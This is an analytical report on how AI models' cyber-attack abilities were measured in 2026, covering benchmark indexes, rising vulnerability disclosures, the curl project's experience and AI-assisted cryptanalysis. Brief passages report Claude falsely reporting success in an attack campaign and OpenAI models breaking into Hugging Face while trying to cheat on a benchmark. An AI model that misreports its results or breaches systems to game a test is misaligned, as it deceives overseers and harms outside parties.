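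Epoch found two reasons why the models had looked equal. First, some of the comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Glasswing's partners received was much stronger, and AISI's results also improved when it tested a newer checkpoint. Second, Mythos scored near the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, so those tests could not show much of a lead.

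Newer tests had that room. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and gives a model credit for each of 16 levels of control it gains. Much of Mythos's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on programs that hold cryptocurrency, so the evidence for a jump is narrower than "about fifteen benchmarks" suggests. Anthropic also made Mythos, but the other three tests came from elsewhere.

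The sceptics were right about the checkpoint some testers had used, but wrong about the model Anthropic's partners received. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is also weak evidence for their view, because GPT-5.5 is the weaker model and the stronger one could still cause harm.

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them, and the index mostly supports the claim about exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call Mythos's exploit development a "step-change" and were most concerned that it could combine the pieces of an exploit into a complete attack. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws. The nearest equivalent is a private Anthropic test in which a model must find a flaw and at least crash the program with it. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5, released in June, 80%.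 This improvement is solid but much less dramatic than the announcement suggested.

### The index since June

By October the best models had moved well past Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores on the Cyber-ECI:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (best open-weight model) | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
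| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* takes its title from GLM-5.3's position in this list. GLM-5.3 is close to GPT-5.5, though still clearly below Mythos, and anyone can download it and run it without a provider's safeguards.

The scores also bear on whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, which AISI had left open in May. By Epoch's June estimates, the three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos was equal to roughly three and a half months of progress on the earlier trend. At that rate, the next six points would take about seven months, and they came within six and a half. Progress seems to have continued at about the old rate from a higher starting point. This calculation is rough because the scores are rounded, and Epoch warns that some are based on only a few tests.

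Index scores can also change when the model hasn't. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch's general index, while Mantell and Stewart's October figures give them 169 and 166. A model can also lead the general index and still trail in a particular field. Lee reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

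### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, introduced a rival scale, the Cyber Weapon Index, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The index is the average of two scores. One is for finding flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code. The other is for how far a model gets, without human help, through a seven-stage break-in on a test network, both with and without stolen login details.

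Booz Allen scores what a model did using the network's own logs, so a model can't gain points by falsely reporting success. In Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

In the original report, 17 of the 18 models got into the network. Four took full control of it, though Booz Allen counts only one as able to complete the entire sequence, perhaps because the others took control only under easier conditions. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, a ranking page last updated on 28 October, covers 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, having taken full control in every attempt, and three models now meet Booz Allen's standard for autonomy. The best score by a Chinese model for carrying out a break-in rose from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model.

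The average is hard to interpret. A model that scores 90 for finding flaws and 50 for breaking in gets the same 70 as a model with the opposite results. Some models also refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked special access from their developers. If a refusal counts as no progress, a model with 70 for finding flaws would average 35, however well it could attack without its safeguards. Such a score may reflect what an ordinary customer can do, but it can't be compared with AISI's results, which come from models with their safeguards off.

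Booz Allen also has a financial interest in the conclusion. It urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence and to achieve "overmatch", or clear superiority, and a government contractor could expect to be paid for that work. This is a reason to give more weight to the logs than to the language about weapons, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, likes the test's simplicity, since real attacks are usually simpler than capture-the-flag challenges. But he has seen little evidence that attackers commonly use AI to find unknown flaws. Old, known flaws still work for them, so half of the index may measure something that most criminals don't yet need.

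### A surge in published flaws

Published security flaws normally receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical.

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published each month by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch later reported that the count was about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement was roughly 490.

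Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* also gives monthly counts for everyone who reports to the catalogue. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | High and critical flaws, all reporters | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | +79% |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | +57% |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | +99% |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | +232% |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | +420% |
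| November 2026 | 7,995 | +389% |

The wider count rose more slowly in the spring, which would make sense if the 21 organisations had earlier access to the best models. But it was already high in March, before Anthropic's announcement, and fell in April. Epoch notes that people were using Mythos to find flaws before the announcement, which may explain part of the March figure.

The catalogue's dates are another reason for caution, because they record when a flaw became public, and organisations usually keep a flaw private until they have a fix. A rise in May may therefore reflect discoveries in March. The delay also varies with how busy people are. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest, so a count of curl's reports would have dropped that month even if researchers had found more flaws.

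The totals also depend on counting rules. Linux began to assign its own catalogue numbers in February 2024 and then gave them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that Google's count of all published flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Epoch's count almost tripled over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252.

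### Better models or more searching

Even with a correct count of published flaws, readers can't tell a better model from a larger search. Suppose an older model has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw on each pass through a program, and a newer one has a 20% chance. Three passes by the newer model would find the flaw 49% of the time, and 14 passes by the older one would find it 51% of the time. An organisation that paid for many more passes would publish more flaws without improving the model.

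Spending did rise sharply. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. AISLE, which makes an AI tool for finding flaws, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. AISLE has a commercial reason to say so, and recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among thousands of files. But the claim fits the view that earlier models could have found many of these flaws if someone had paid for the search.

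The organisations that used Mythos gave it strong reviews. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These partners received free access, and Palo Alto's figure includes OpenAI's models, so the reviews don't isolate what Mythos added.

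Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Mythos's clearer advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This could matter a great deal, because people have to check each report. In the example above, the older model's 14 passes might also produce many more mistaken reports, and checking them could cost more than running the model.

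Later counts further weaken the link to Mythos. The security company VulnCheck could attribute only 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic by 9 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). In the first ten months of the year, the catalogue gained about 49,000 more entries than it would have at the 2025 rate, so Anthropic's share of the increase was under 1%. That share understates the model's effect, because partners can publish what they found with Mythos under their own names. But the surge almost certainly has many causes, including other AI models and many more people using them.

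Most of what Anthropic has found is also still missing from public records. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic's own figures, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), are 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed repairs. The two sets of figures evidently count different things, but both show that far more flaws have been found than fixed. With such a backlog, the number of published flaws depends as much on how fast people can process reports as on how well models can find flaws.

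Published flaws also haven't necessarily been exploited. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The yearly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, well below the growth in published flaws. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers exploiting known flaws faster, and AI may help them work out the original flaw from its fix.

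### What happened at curl

The best-documented single case is curl, whose code people and AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) records that the first Mythos scan found only one vulnerability, of low severity, although Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had expected a long list. Someone else with access to Mythos produced the report for him in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code, but his team rejected three as documented behaviour and classed another as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

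Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes at curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he recognised that the comparison was unfair because the earlier tools had searched first and found the easier bugs. The result is good evidence that AI was already finding real flaws before Mythos, but much weaker evidence of how Mythos and the earlier tools would compare on code new to both.

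Epoch inferred in June that the earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos could otherwise have found. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his related posts describe it as one of the worst in a long time, although he thought a successful attack was unlikely outside a test. If the flaw was already in the code in May, all the earlier searches missed it. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so the discovery can't be credited to a specific one.

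The scanner's next results were less impressive. In November it reported 45 vulnerabilities at once, and curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all, and one as completely wrong because its proposed repair would have created the flaw it described. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered for security, whereas Epoch saw that judgment as one of Mythos's advantages. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had decided to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

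By then, Stenberg wrote, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months. The invented flaws he had complained about in 2025 had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026. This improvement is harder to explain by spending alone. Paying for more searches with the old models would have produced more false reports, but the maintainers received more accurate ones.

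### Capabilities known from a result

Some abilities have been discovered without a test designed to measure them. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Epoch, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time AISI tested it on the Zero Energy range. The stronger model's involvement may explain the difference, but failing on one range didn't rule out GPT-5.6 Sol playing a part in a real break-in.

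Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, provides another example. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The HAWK attack was easy to verify, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it worked. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof of the claim, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

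On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced a more serious result. Researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep online communication secure. These weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, which referred to the discoveries on 2 December when it called for a faster move to those standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

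This ability did not show up in any benchmark score. Most tests in the Cyber-ECI use known flaws, because a scoring program needs an answer to check against, while these weaknesses were new. The companies are withholding the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The announcement therefore establishes that models can contribute to such a discovery, but not how often they would succeed, how much the researchers guided them, or when they first became able to do it.
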